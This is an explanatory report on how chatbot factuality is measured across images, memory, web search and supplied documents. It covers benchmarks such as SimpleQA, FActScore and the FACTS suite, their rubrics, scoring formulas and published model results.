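# Measuring the factuality of chatbots: answers from images, memory, web search and documents

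## What does it mean for a chatbot's answer to be factual, and why test four settings?

A chatbot's answer is factual if its claims are correct, judged against either the world or a source the user supplied. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. These models write fluently even when the content is wrong, so researchers measure factuality with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers.

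One benchmark is rarely enough to measure how factual a chatbot is, because a chatbot can get its facts from an image, its training, a web search or a document. The correct answer to "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", for example, changed from 324 to 330 metres in March 2022, when engineers fitted a new antenna.

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photo and asks how tall the tower in it is. The model has to recognise the tower before it can give a height. The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, but that answer is wrong if the photo shows the half-size copy in Las Vegas. If the user instead asks about the Eiffel Tower in text, with search switched off, the model has to rely on its training. A lot of its training text was written before a new antenna raised the height from 324 to 330 metres, so it may well answer 324. With search switched on, the model can look up the height, but it may find an old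 page or one that leaves out the antennas. Finally, if the user attaches a 2019 travel report that gives the height as 324 metres and asks for the figure in the report, 324 is correct and a model that answers 330 has failed the task.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a huge body of text. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state from those weights alone, without a search or a document. A closed-book test measures this knowledge.

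Pretraining text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses an analogy to explain the errors that result. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of labelled photos, but no number of photos will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a picture, because birthdays follow no pattern. Similarly, language models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't learn rare facts this way.

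Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this idea into a theorem. They imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, which someone has to sort. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

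error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − calibration gap.

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates and one right one, and the calibration gap, roughly the distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, should shrink as pretraining succeeds. So when no pattern separates true statements from false ones, some false statements are unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

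The theorem covers a model fresh from pretraining. Later training reduces the errors, search can fill a gap, and a model can always decline to answer. But finished products still give confident wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". ChatGPT offered a statistical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme. Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, which is a confident claim that is false or that the required source does not support. Benchmarks define the hallucination rate differently, so a rate means little without its definition.

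### True of the world, or grounded in a source

The "or" in that definition means an answer can satisfy one half and fail the other. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality with respect to material in the prompt from factuality with respect to the world at large. An answer is grounded when the material in the prompt supports it, whether or not that material is true. With the 2019 report attached, "324 metres" is grounded but false of the tower today, while "330 metres" is true but ungrounded. Which of the two answers a grader passes therefore depends on whether they check against the report or the world.

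Both standards are useful. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants its actual terms, even if they differ from those such contracts normally have. Jacovi and colleagues use the strict standard in their test, so the model must keep to the document even where it conflicts with the model's own knowledge.

Earlier benchmarks differed on whether to judge a claim against the real world or against a source. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if astrologers believe it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a source that users trust, in this case Wikipedia, supports each claim. It uses this test rather than a single global truth because sources often conflict.

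A source can also contradict itself. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 errors by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, and one was about the film *Kick* and its director, Sajid Nadiadwala. A table in Wikipedia correctly listed one award for a debut director, but a sentence there credited the film with several. The chatbot's answer matched the sentence, and the annotators marked it as unsupported. To do that, they had to decide which part of Wikipedia was true, not just whether the answer matched it.

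A source may also lack the information needed to check a claim. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three families of models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and a selection of web pages. In a random sample, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted about 1%, and were insufficient to settle the other 30.5%. The unsettled claims might be obscure facts or plausible inventions. The models' accuracy is about 68% if a tester counts these claims as errors and above 98% if the tester drops them. This gap helps explain why most benchmark makers start from questions whose answers they already know.

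### Questions, standards and graders

A factuality benchmark needs questions, a standard for each question, and a grader that compares the chatbot's answer with the standard. The standard may be a gold answer (a single reference answer such as a name or a date), a rubric (a checklist of facts that people have written for that question) or a document. The grader may be a person, but now it is more often a judge model, a second language model that also makes some mistakes.

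Grading is easiest when the answer is short. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The reference answer is Michio Sugeno, so a grader only has to check that the reply gives this name and says nothing that contradicts it.

Most of the effort goes into writing questions that have only one answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the question writers had to specify "which city" or "which company". A question about a character's partner in a television series must name the season, because the answer can change from one season to the next. A second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and Wei and colleagues kept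 only the questions on which the two agreed. They still estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, mostly because a question is ambiguous, reputable sources disagree, or more than one answer is correct.

A long answer has no single thing to look for. Min and colleagues asked models for short biographies and found that an average sentence from ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong either way. So they split each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. The averages ran from 26 per biography for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to 41 for PerplexityAI. People then checked every fact against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. The score is a simple fraction, averaged over the biographies that a model did not decline to write:

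FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in the answer.

This scoring method gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. It also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

Jacovi and colleagues use a much stricter rule for long answers about documents, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. A text with 34 supported claims out of 35 would score 97% under the first rule and zero under this one. Longer answers are also more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 35 claims would pass only about half the time. Percentages from tests of long answers therefore can't be compared with those from tests of short ones, even for the same model.

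Wei and colleagues leave open whether skill at giving short factual answers carries over to writing long texts. The biographies give some reason for doubt, because errors became more frequent towards the end of each text, and a one-line answer is too short for that to happen.

### From single tests to the FACTS suite

For several years, each benchmark tested only one aspect of factuality. Lin and colleagues, for example, tested models on 817 questions that targeted popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models generally did worst. Lin and colleagues favored the explanation that larger models had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. They counted "No comment" as truthful, so they also scored whether each answer was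 informative. The same GPT-3 model's answers were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time.

FActScore followed in 2023 with its biographies, on which ChatGPT scored 58%. PerplexityAI reached only 71%, even though it could search the web and in principle copy from the same Wikipedia page the annotators used. This was an early sign that access to the right source does not guarantee a right answer. SimpleQA tested memory in late 2024, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrected it and trimmed it to 1,000 questions, which models answer without tools. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) added a large test of the document setting in December 2024, with 1,719 tasks that each include a document and an instruction to rely on nothing else.

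Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues combined four settings in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025). They kept the 1,719 document tasks, changed the judge models, and added tests for images, memory and search. They tested all four because a model can be good at summarising a document and poor at recalling facts, or the other way round. In their results, OpenAI's o3 got 57% on the memory questions and 36% on the document tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 31% and 62%. If one test were simply harder, both models would have done worse on it. Newer models have since replaced these two, but the reversal is a good reason not to infer one skill from another.

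| Setting | Source of the facts | Public questions | Private questions | Standard of correctness | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | An image, plus parametric knowledge | 711 | 811 | Rubric written by people | Free text, often a paragraph or more |
| Parametric | Parametric knowledge alone | 1,052 | 1,052 | Gold answer with support in Wikipedia | A name, number, date or place |
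| Search | Web pages, through one search tool for all models | 890 | 994 | Gold answer | Short answer |
| Grounding | A supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) | 860 | 859 | The document itself | Long answer |

The questions differ a good deal between settings, as three examples from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) show. An image question shows a photo of a small brown butterfly and asks for its genus. A memory question asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American detective series. A search question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The model must first identify the boxers from clues, such as whom one of them beat in 1960.

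The settings partly overlap. The butterfly question tests both recognition and memory because a genus isn't visible in a photo, so a wrong answer does not by itself show which failed. Cheng and colleagues average the four results into a single FACTS Score, but they advise readers to look at the four separately for the most complete picture.

They also name some gaps, including video and fast-changing information. For the search questions, human raters rejected any answer that seemed likely to change within five years. This keeps the gold answers valid, but it also removes a kind of question that people often ask chatbots. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test that included such questions. Full Fact's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, including questions on voter ID and asylum support.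 Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, an error that the FACTS questions largely avoid by design.

Full Fact also scored whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer from one day to the next. Google has since built a test of this consistency. Kelly (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, announced its 544 prompts in November 2026. Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, says the test is meant to check whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight rewordings.

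### Public and private questions

The FACTS suite has 3,513 public questions, which anyone can download and run, and the organisers keep another 3,716 private. The split guards against contamination, in which test questions and their answers end up in a model's training text, so the model can repeat an answer it has seen without having the skill being tested. This may happen by accident, since training text comes largely from the web, or developers may deliberately tune a model to the published questions.

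The organisers hide the questions in the private set, but the facts behind them are often public. For the memory test this is deliberate. Cheng and colleagues chose facts that appear in Wikipedia because every major model has probably trained on it. Hiding the questions also gives only partial protection, because the published accuracy in each setting averages the public and private sets, so a model that had memorised the public answers would still score higher. A large gap between its public and private results would be a sign of this, but the main results table shows only the combined figure.

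Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, holds the private sets, runs the models and publishes the results. This keeps the withheld questions away from outside developers, but the test is not independent of Google, which owns Kaggle and builds the Gemini models on the leaderboard. Aaron and Risdal's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* lists Meg Risdal as a product lead at Kaggle, and she also co-wrote the FACTS paper. Full Fact objects to arrangements of this general kind, arguing that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework". Its own staff marked the chatbots' answers by hand, which limited its first report to 22 questions, compared with more than 7,000 in the FACTS suite.

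## How is an answer about an image checked for facts?

Full Fact's staff marked every answer by hand, which is slow. For FACTS Multimodal, the image test in the FACTS suite, people write a rubric once for each question, and a judge model then compares each chatbot's answer with it.

Cheng and colleagues drew the questions from several sources to reflect what real users ask, and kept only those that seek objective information. A user may want a detailed description of a picture, a number from a chart, the name of an object, or a conclusion drawn from a scene. Most answers are several sentences long, so the judge has to check many claims at once.

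### The rubric and its two verdicts

To write a rubric, human annotators list the relevant facts and divide them into two groups. Essential facts are those that a complete and satisfactory answer must contain, while non-essential facts are other relevant details, such as where someone took the photo. The judge model then gives two yes-or-no verdicts on the chatbot's answer:

- **Coverage:** the answer includes the essential facts.
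- **No-contradiction:** nothing in the answer conflicts with the rubric (including its non-essential facts), with common knowledge or with the image.

An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both the coverage and contradiction verdicts, and a model's accuracy is the percentage of its answers that pass both. Without the coverage verdict, a model could pass with an unhelpful answer like "This is a train", because it contradicts nothing.

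Cheng and colleagues give the example of a photo of an orange locomotive, with the question "What is this and what year was it introduced?" The rubric's two essential facts are that the picture shows locomotive 2203 of the Sonora-Baja California railway and that it was introduced in 1949. The non-essential facts are that the train stands in the National Museum of Mexican Railways, that it has "2203" across its front, and that it is orange and the day is sunny.

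The chatbot named the locomotive and the museum correctly but got the date wrong. It wrote that the manufacturer introduced the model line in 1939, built this unit in 1945 and sold it to the railway in 1964. The judge recorded the answer as 50% complete because it covered one of the two essential facts, so it failed on coverage. The same mistake made it fail on no-contradiction, because the judge found that 1939 and 1945 contradict the correct year, 1949.

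An answer can also cover every essential fact and still fail. Another request was for an elaborate description of a mural by the artist Kay Rosen, which shows the first nine letters of the alphabet. The essential facts were the nine letters, the white paint of A to G, the yellow paint of H and I (which spell "hi"), and the white brick wall. The chatbot covered all four, but it also described the artist's signature as small white text in the bottom right corner of the mural. According to a non-essential fact in the rubric, the name is in black text below the mural, so the judge recorded a contradiction and the whole description counted as inaccurate.

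The chatbot could have avoided this error without losing credit by leaving out the signature, which was not an essential fact. Non-essential facts can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it. This creates an incentive to leave them out, which is slightly odd when the request called for an elaborate description.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the rubric

The main strength of a rubric is that it turns a difficult visual problem into a fairly easy reading problem. In the butterfly question, for instance, the rubric lists the correct genus, *Racta*. A judge model might be unable to identify the butterfly itself, but it can easily detect that an answer of "*Thymelicus*" doesn't match. The judge also checks every chatbot's answer against the same list of facts and outputs its reasons, so a person who doubts a verdict can see which fact it rests on.

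The result depends heavily on what the annotators consider essential. In the mural example, the colour of the wall is essential but the artist's name is not, while someone who wants to know who painted the mural would rank them the other way round. Annotators have much less room to disagree when the user has asked only for a butterfly's genus, so verdicts on narrow questions are probably more dependable than those on open descriptions.

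A rubric may also accept only one reading of an ambiguous question. "Introduced" could refer to the locomotive's model line, this particular unit or its arrival at the railway. The chatbot gave a separate date for each, but the rubric lists only 1949, with no note on which event it refers to. If the annotators got that year wrong, the judge would fail a correct answer. Even SimpleQA's short questions include a few faulty ones, and a rubric of seven facts has more room for error.

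The rubric can't list everything a chatbot might write. It doesn't mention the sale of the locomotive in 1964, and the judge's explanation doesn't mention that date. The judge can check such claims only against the image and its own general knowledge, so it may well miss an obscure false one. Long answers contain more of these claims, but also more claims that the judge can catch.

It is also somewhat unclear how complete an answer has to be. Cheng and colleagues define coverage as including the essential facts, which most readers would take to mean all of them. But when they checked the judge against human raters, they converted the percentage of facts covered into a yes or a no with a threshold of 0.5, "to ensure most facts are covered". An answer with three of a rubric's four essential facts would pass this threshold even though it fails the definition. If the leaderboard uses the threshold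 too, some of its "accurate" answers are missing essential facts. The locomotive answer, at 50%, is exactly at the threshold, though its contradiction would fail it anyway. The judge's verdicts also differ fairly often from those of human raters, which matters most for answers this near the threshold.

### What the scores of late 2025 showed

No model reached 50% on images when Cheng and colleagues published their results in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 46.9%, followed by the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 46.1% and GPT-5 with 44.1%. The margin of error, about 3.6 points either way, was too large to rank these three reliably. Grok 4 scored 25.7%. Google DeepMind noted that scores on images were generally the lowest in the suite. The best scores in the other three settings ranged from 74% to 84%.

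The two verdicts are more informative than the accuracy alone. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the published rates by subtraction. For example, 67.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers passed on coverage and 46.9% passed on both verdicts, so 20.8% passed on coverage only.

| Model | Coverage | No-contradiction | Passed both (accuracy) | Coverage only | No-contradiction only | Failed both |
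|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 reached similar accuracy. Gemini included more of the facts that annotators considered essential, but it also contradicted the rubric, the image or common knowledge more often than GPT-5 did. Cheng and colleagues describe the Gemini family as recall-oriented, meaning that it tends to include the relevant facts, and the GPT models as precision-oriented, meaning that what they include tends to be right.

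Whether a missing detail is better than a wrong one depends on the user. Someone who notices that an answer is incomplete can ask a follow-up question, while a wrong detail in a fluent paragraph is easy to miss. But a blind person who asks for a description of a photo may not know that anything is missing.

A model's answers can contain more contradictions without covering more. Grok 4 covered slightly less than GPT-5, yet 68% of its answers contained a contradiction, compared with 35% of GPT-5's. Longer answers might explain part of this difference, but extra length that doesn't increase coverage mostly adds risk of error.

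### Failing to see and failing to know

A wrong answer to the butterfly question may come from misreading the image or from missing knowledge, and examining one such answer closely doesn't settle which. The photo shows *Racta apella*, a skipper butterfly from South and Central America. The chatbot answered *Thymelicus* and suggested two species that are common in Europe. It got the family right and pointed to the hooked antennae, which are also in the rubric, so it had perceived much of the butterfly correctly. It may have overlooked a marking that distinguishes the two genera, or it may never have learned what a *Racta* looks like. The judge recorded 0% coverage and a contradiction, which fits either explanation.

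The rubric sometimes helps show why an answer was wrong. In the locomotive example, the two essential facts were the train's identity and its date. The chatbot got the identity right and the date wrong, which suggests a problem with its knowledge (or with the rubric) rather than with how it read the image. But the published accuracy doesn't separate facts that identify what is pictured from other facts about it.

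Comparing scores across the FACTS settings also suggests that seeing and describing matter more in the image test than recalling obscure facts. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scored 16% on the memory questions, while GPT-5 scored 56%. On images the two were almost level, at 41.5% and 44.1%. If most image questions depended on rare facts, the smaller model should have fallen much further behind. This is only indirect evidence, because the memory questions are ones that other models had already failed.

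WorldVQA, a benchmark from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes a more direct approach and tests only whether a model can name what a picture shows. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports that early in 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.4%, followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%. Models did relatively well on brands and sports, and much worse on nature and culture. The Decoder attributes this to brands and sports being common in training data from the web. If so, recognition depends partly on knowledge, because a model can only name a thing whose appearance it has learned.

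Follow-up questions can also separate failures of recognition from gaps in knowledge. *SimpleVQA*, by Xianfu Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses them with a set of 2,025 short questions about images, about half in Chinese and half in English. (The first author of the FACTS paper is a different Cheng, Aileen.) For a question such as "In what year was the person in the image born?", the researchers added a simpler one, "Who is the person in the image?" A model that fails the simpler question has failed to recognise the person. If a model still gets the year wrong after the researchers tell it the name, they conclude that it lacks the knowledge.

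They ran this test on 569 of the harder questions. Supplying the subject's name raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56% to 62%, and that of InternVL2.5, an open model, from 55% to 70%. Recognition was therefore part of the problem, but 30% to 38% of the answers were wrong even with the name. GPT-4o had been unable to name the subject in 43% of cases, so its small gain suggests that it had little information about many of the subjects it failed to recognise. OpenAI's o1-preview, given the name but no picture, scored 63%, slightly higher than GPT-4o with both.

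Cheng, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models could guess the answers without seeing the images. Eight models got between 2% and 10% right, which suggests that the questions do depend on the images. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 91% of the questions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave wrong answers to 61%.

### A third kind of failure

A model may recognise what is in a picture and know the relevant fact, but still fail to connect the two. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) designed checks that can detect this. They tested four fairly small open models on almost 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. Before the tests, they removed every question that any of the four models could answer when the picture was replaced with a blank white one.

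The first check is whether the model recognizes what the image shows. If the photo shows a pale tussock moth, the researchers ask the model whether it is a pale tussock moth, and then whether it is each of three other species chosen at random. The model passes only if it answers yes to the right name and no to the other three. Random answers would pass one time in 16.

If the model passes but gets the original question wrong, the researchers put the name into the question and keep the photo attached. For example, "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?" If the model now answers correctly, it had learned the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the photo without the name in the question. Vo and colleagues call this an unrecallable fact, or an unknown fact if the model is still wrong.

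Two examples show that errors in recognising an image and errors made after recognition can look similar in the answer. Asked which country a palace complex was in, one model answered Beijing because it had mistaken a photo of Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City. Another model recognised the pale tussock moth but placed it on the east coast of North America, though the species is native to Europe and Asia.

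Unknown facts were usually the largest group. They accounted for 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals, depending on the model, and about 37% of the questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Recognition failures made up 6% to 26% of the first set and 9% to 23% of the second. Unrecallable facts made up 13% to 21% across both. Vo and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests an explanation for this last group. A model processes its input in a sequence of layers, and it may identify the subject of a picture too late in the sequence to look up facts about it. Prompting the model to name the subject before it answers helps, which fits this explanation.

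These figures probably overstate how often knowledge is the problem. Confirming a name is easier than coming up with one, and a randomly chosen alternative is often easy to rule out. A model could accept "*Racta*" for the butterfly, reject three unrelated insects and still be unable to tell a *Racta* from a *Thymelicus*. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the recognition check even if it identifies the subject too coarsely. The four models are also far weaker than the leading ones, with a best success rate of 35%, so the proportions may not hold for a current chatbot.

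### Image tests in late 2026

Newer tests often let a model use tools to examine an image before it answers. *VIALS-AA* (2026) measures how well models interpret scientific images when they can run code and zoom in. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adapted the test from a benchmark by Handshake AI and runs each of the 161 tasks three times. It gives credit for a task only if all three answers are correct, on the grounds that scientists can't rely on a result that changes between runs.

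Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in early November 2026, solving 103 tasks (64%). GPT-6 Astra solved 101. Requiring a model to be right all three times lowered some models' scores a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi was right all three times on only 45% of all tasks, compared with 63% for Astra.

One task uses an image from gel electrophoresis, a laboratory method that separates proteins by size. The model has to find protein spot 22 and estimate its molecular weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image, looked at it and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured carefully and reached the same answer, placing the faint spot at about 49 kilodaltons and the printed label "22" at about 53. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and answered 50–70 kilodaltons. Artificial Analysis suggests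 that it measured from the label instead of the spot. This is a clear failure of seeing, since the scale is in the picture and the task needs no rare fact.

Google DeepMind's newer image benchmark, *MKA* (Multimodal Knowledge Agent), is closer to office work. It has 200 tasks written by professionals such as architects, physicians and surveyors (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026). Each task comes with 2 to 45 files, and most require a finished document, such as a report or a slide deck. In one published example, the model has to recognise Nottingham from an unlabelled map, combine the map with data on buildings and sunlight, and write a report on the five best council buildings for rooftop solar panels. The model can run code, view images and search the web.

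MKA also uses rubrics written by people, but with an average of 71 criteria per task and with partial credit. Experts give each criterion a weight from 1 to 5, and the score for a task is

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

If a task had three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that missed only the last would score 80%. But under the FACTS rule, one contradiction reduces an answer's score to zero. Singh and colleagues decided against an all-or-nothing score because one small slip, or one error by the judge, would fail an answer to a task with more than 70 criteria. In their comparison with human experts, the judge wrongly failed about 2% of the criteria that the experts had passed. If such errors are independent, a flawless report judged on 71 criteria would get full marks only about one time in five.

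With partial credit, an answer can get a high score and still contain errors. Factual accuracy also makes up only 75% of the MKA score's weighting, and visual design makes up the other 25%, according to Google's launch post, quoted in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026).

On the public leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%, though the differences between these three are within the margin of error. This main score covers only the harder criteria, those that four older models did not all pass reliably. With the easier criteria included, the three models scored between 71% and 73%. No model led in all ten fields. Gemini 4 Carbon was best in healthcare, for example, and Claude Opus 5.5 in construction.

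| Test | Material | Tools | Form of answer | What earns credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Multimodal | An image and a question | None, only parametric knowledge | Free text | Passing both verdicts | 46.9% (December 2025) |
| VIALS-AA | Scientific images | Code and image inspection | Short answer | A correct answer in all three runs | 64% (November 2026) |
| MKA | 2 to 45 files per task | Code, image viewing and web search | Usually a finished document | Each of the harder criteria met, by weight | 57% (November 2026) |

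The models improved between the tests, but the tasks, the tools and the rules for earning credit also changed, so the difference between 47% and 64% in the last column doesn't measure progress.

Access to tools also makes it harder to tell how much a score depends on sight. Singh and colleagues took away Gemini 4 Carbon's image viewer and ran the tests again. On GDPval, an earlier benchmark of professional tasks, its score stayed at 88%, so text and spreadsheets had evidently been enough. On MKA it lost 6 points on the harder criteria, a smaller drop than one might expect on a test built around drawings, maps and scans. The model had used workarounds, for example writing code that redrew parts of an image as patterns of text characters. These worked fairly well for clean technical drawings but failed in the researchers' case studies of photographs and medical images, where the model's scores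 fell by 34 to 72 points.

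## How do benchmarks measure what a model knows from memory?

In a test of memory, the model gets only a short question, so a correct answer has to come from knowledge stored in its parameters or from a lucky guess. The hard part of building such a test is choosing which facts to ask about. OpenAI had people think up the questions for SimpleQA. For FACTS Parametric, the memory test in the FACTS suite, Google started from questions that interest many users. Artificial Analysis had an AI agent write questions from professional sources for its benchmark AA-Omniscience.

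### SimpleQA and its three grades

SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult. The question writers read answers to each question from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong. The Decoder (2024) missed this in its first article about SimpleQA and later corrected it.

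Questions that GPT-4 gets wrong might be easy for another company's models, so Wei and colleagues also tested Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly, so the questions were hard for both. Wei and colleagues also allowed only questions answerable by the end of 2023, to avoid favouring models with newer training text.

A judge model grades every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer is correct if it contains his name and nothing that contradicts it, so it can also include the minutes of his goals. It is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference, even tentatively, as when an answer names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too. It is not attempted if it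 neither gives the name nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know" or advice to look online.

The "not attempted" grade shows differences between models that the share of correct answers does not. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini got similar shares of the questions right, 8.6% and 8.1%. But GPT-4o mini answered almost everything and was wrong on 90.5% of the questions, while o1-mini declined 28.5% and was wrong on 63.4%. The o1 models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that this may help them recognise when they don't know something.

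Wei and colleagues tested in two ways whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. First, they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, but the stated confidence was consistently too high. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and counted how often its most common answer came up. Frequent answers were more often right, and for o1-preview the frequency roughly matched the accuracy. How often a model repeats an answer may therefore be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states.

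### Four numbers from three grades

FACTS Parametric uses the same grades, plus "unknown" for the few cases in which the judge can't tell whether the answer matches the reference. Cheng and colleagues turn the grades into four numbers:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

hedging rate = questions not attempted ÷ all questions

attempted accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions attempted

F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy ÷ (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

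GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the questions correctly and didn't attempt 13.3%. It attempted the other 86.7%, so its attempted accuracy is 55.7 ÷ 86.7, or about 64%. (The published figure is 64.3%, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers.) Its F1 is 2 × 55.7 × 64.3 ÷ (55.7 + 64.3), or 59.7.

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. This matters because a model could get a perfect attempted accuracy by answering only one question in a thousand and getting it right. Its F1 would be just 0.2%. The formula also simplifies to

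F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + questions attempted),

which makes it easier to see why F1 favours an honest "I don't know" over a wrong answer. Neither adds to the correct answers, but the wrong answer adds to the questions attempted and so lowers the score.

Accuracy and F1 can rank two models differently. Out of every 1,000 questions, OpenAI's o3 got about 570 right and 411 wrong, and declined 19. GPT-5 got 557 right and 310 wrong, and declined 133. o3 had the higher accuracy, but GPT-5 had the higher F1 (59.7 against 57.6) because it gave 101 fewer wrong answers.

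### What Google found wrong with SimpleQA

SimpleQA's question writers could choose their own subjects, and some apparently kept reusing one that worked. The set contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about the codes of Indian vehicle-registration offices and seven about which episode of *South Park* something happens in. *SimpleQA Verified*, a paper by Google researchers, suggests that many of these series came from single writers with poor incentives. A model that knew the founding dates of the Colombian municipalities could gain almost three percentage points from those questions.

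The researchers also found that some reference answers were wrong and that the set was unbalanced. A third of the answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates would look bad at facts in general. They cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages and recorded how Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 changed.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
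| Drop questions with similar meaning or wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Drop questions with ambiguous or conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

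About a quarter of the dropped questions were removed because the publishers had limited how AI companies may use their sites, rather than for poor quality.

When checking for conflicting sources, the Google researchers dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) and corrected some others. Wei and colleagues had estimated that only about 3% of SimpleQA was faulty. Both figures may be fair, because in earlier steps the Google researchers had favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong when choosing which ones to keep. A question with a wrong reference answer looks extremely hard, since even a model that knows the fact is marked wrong. Selecting for difficulty therefore tends to collect faulty questions along with hard ones.

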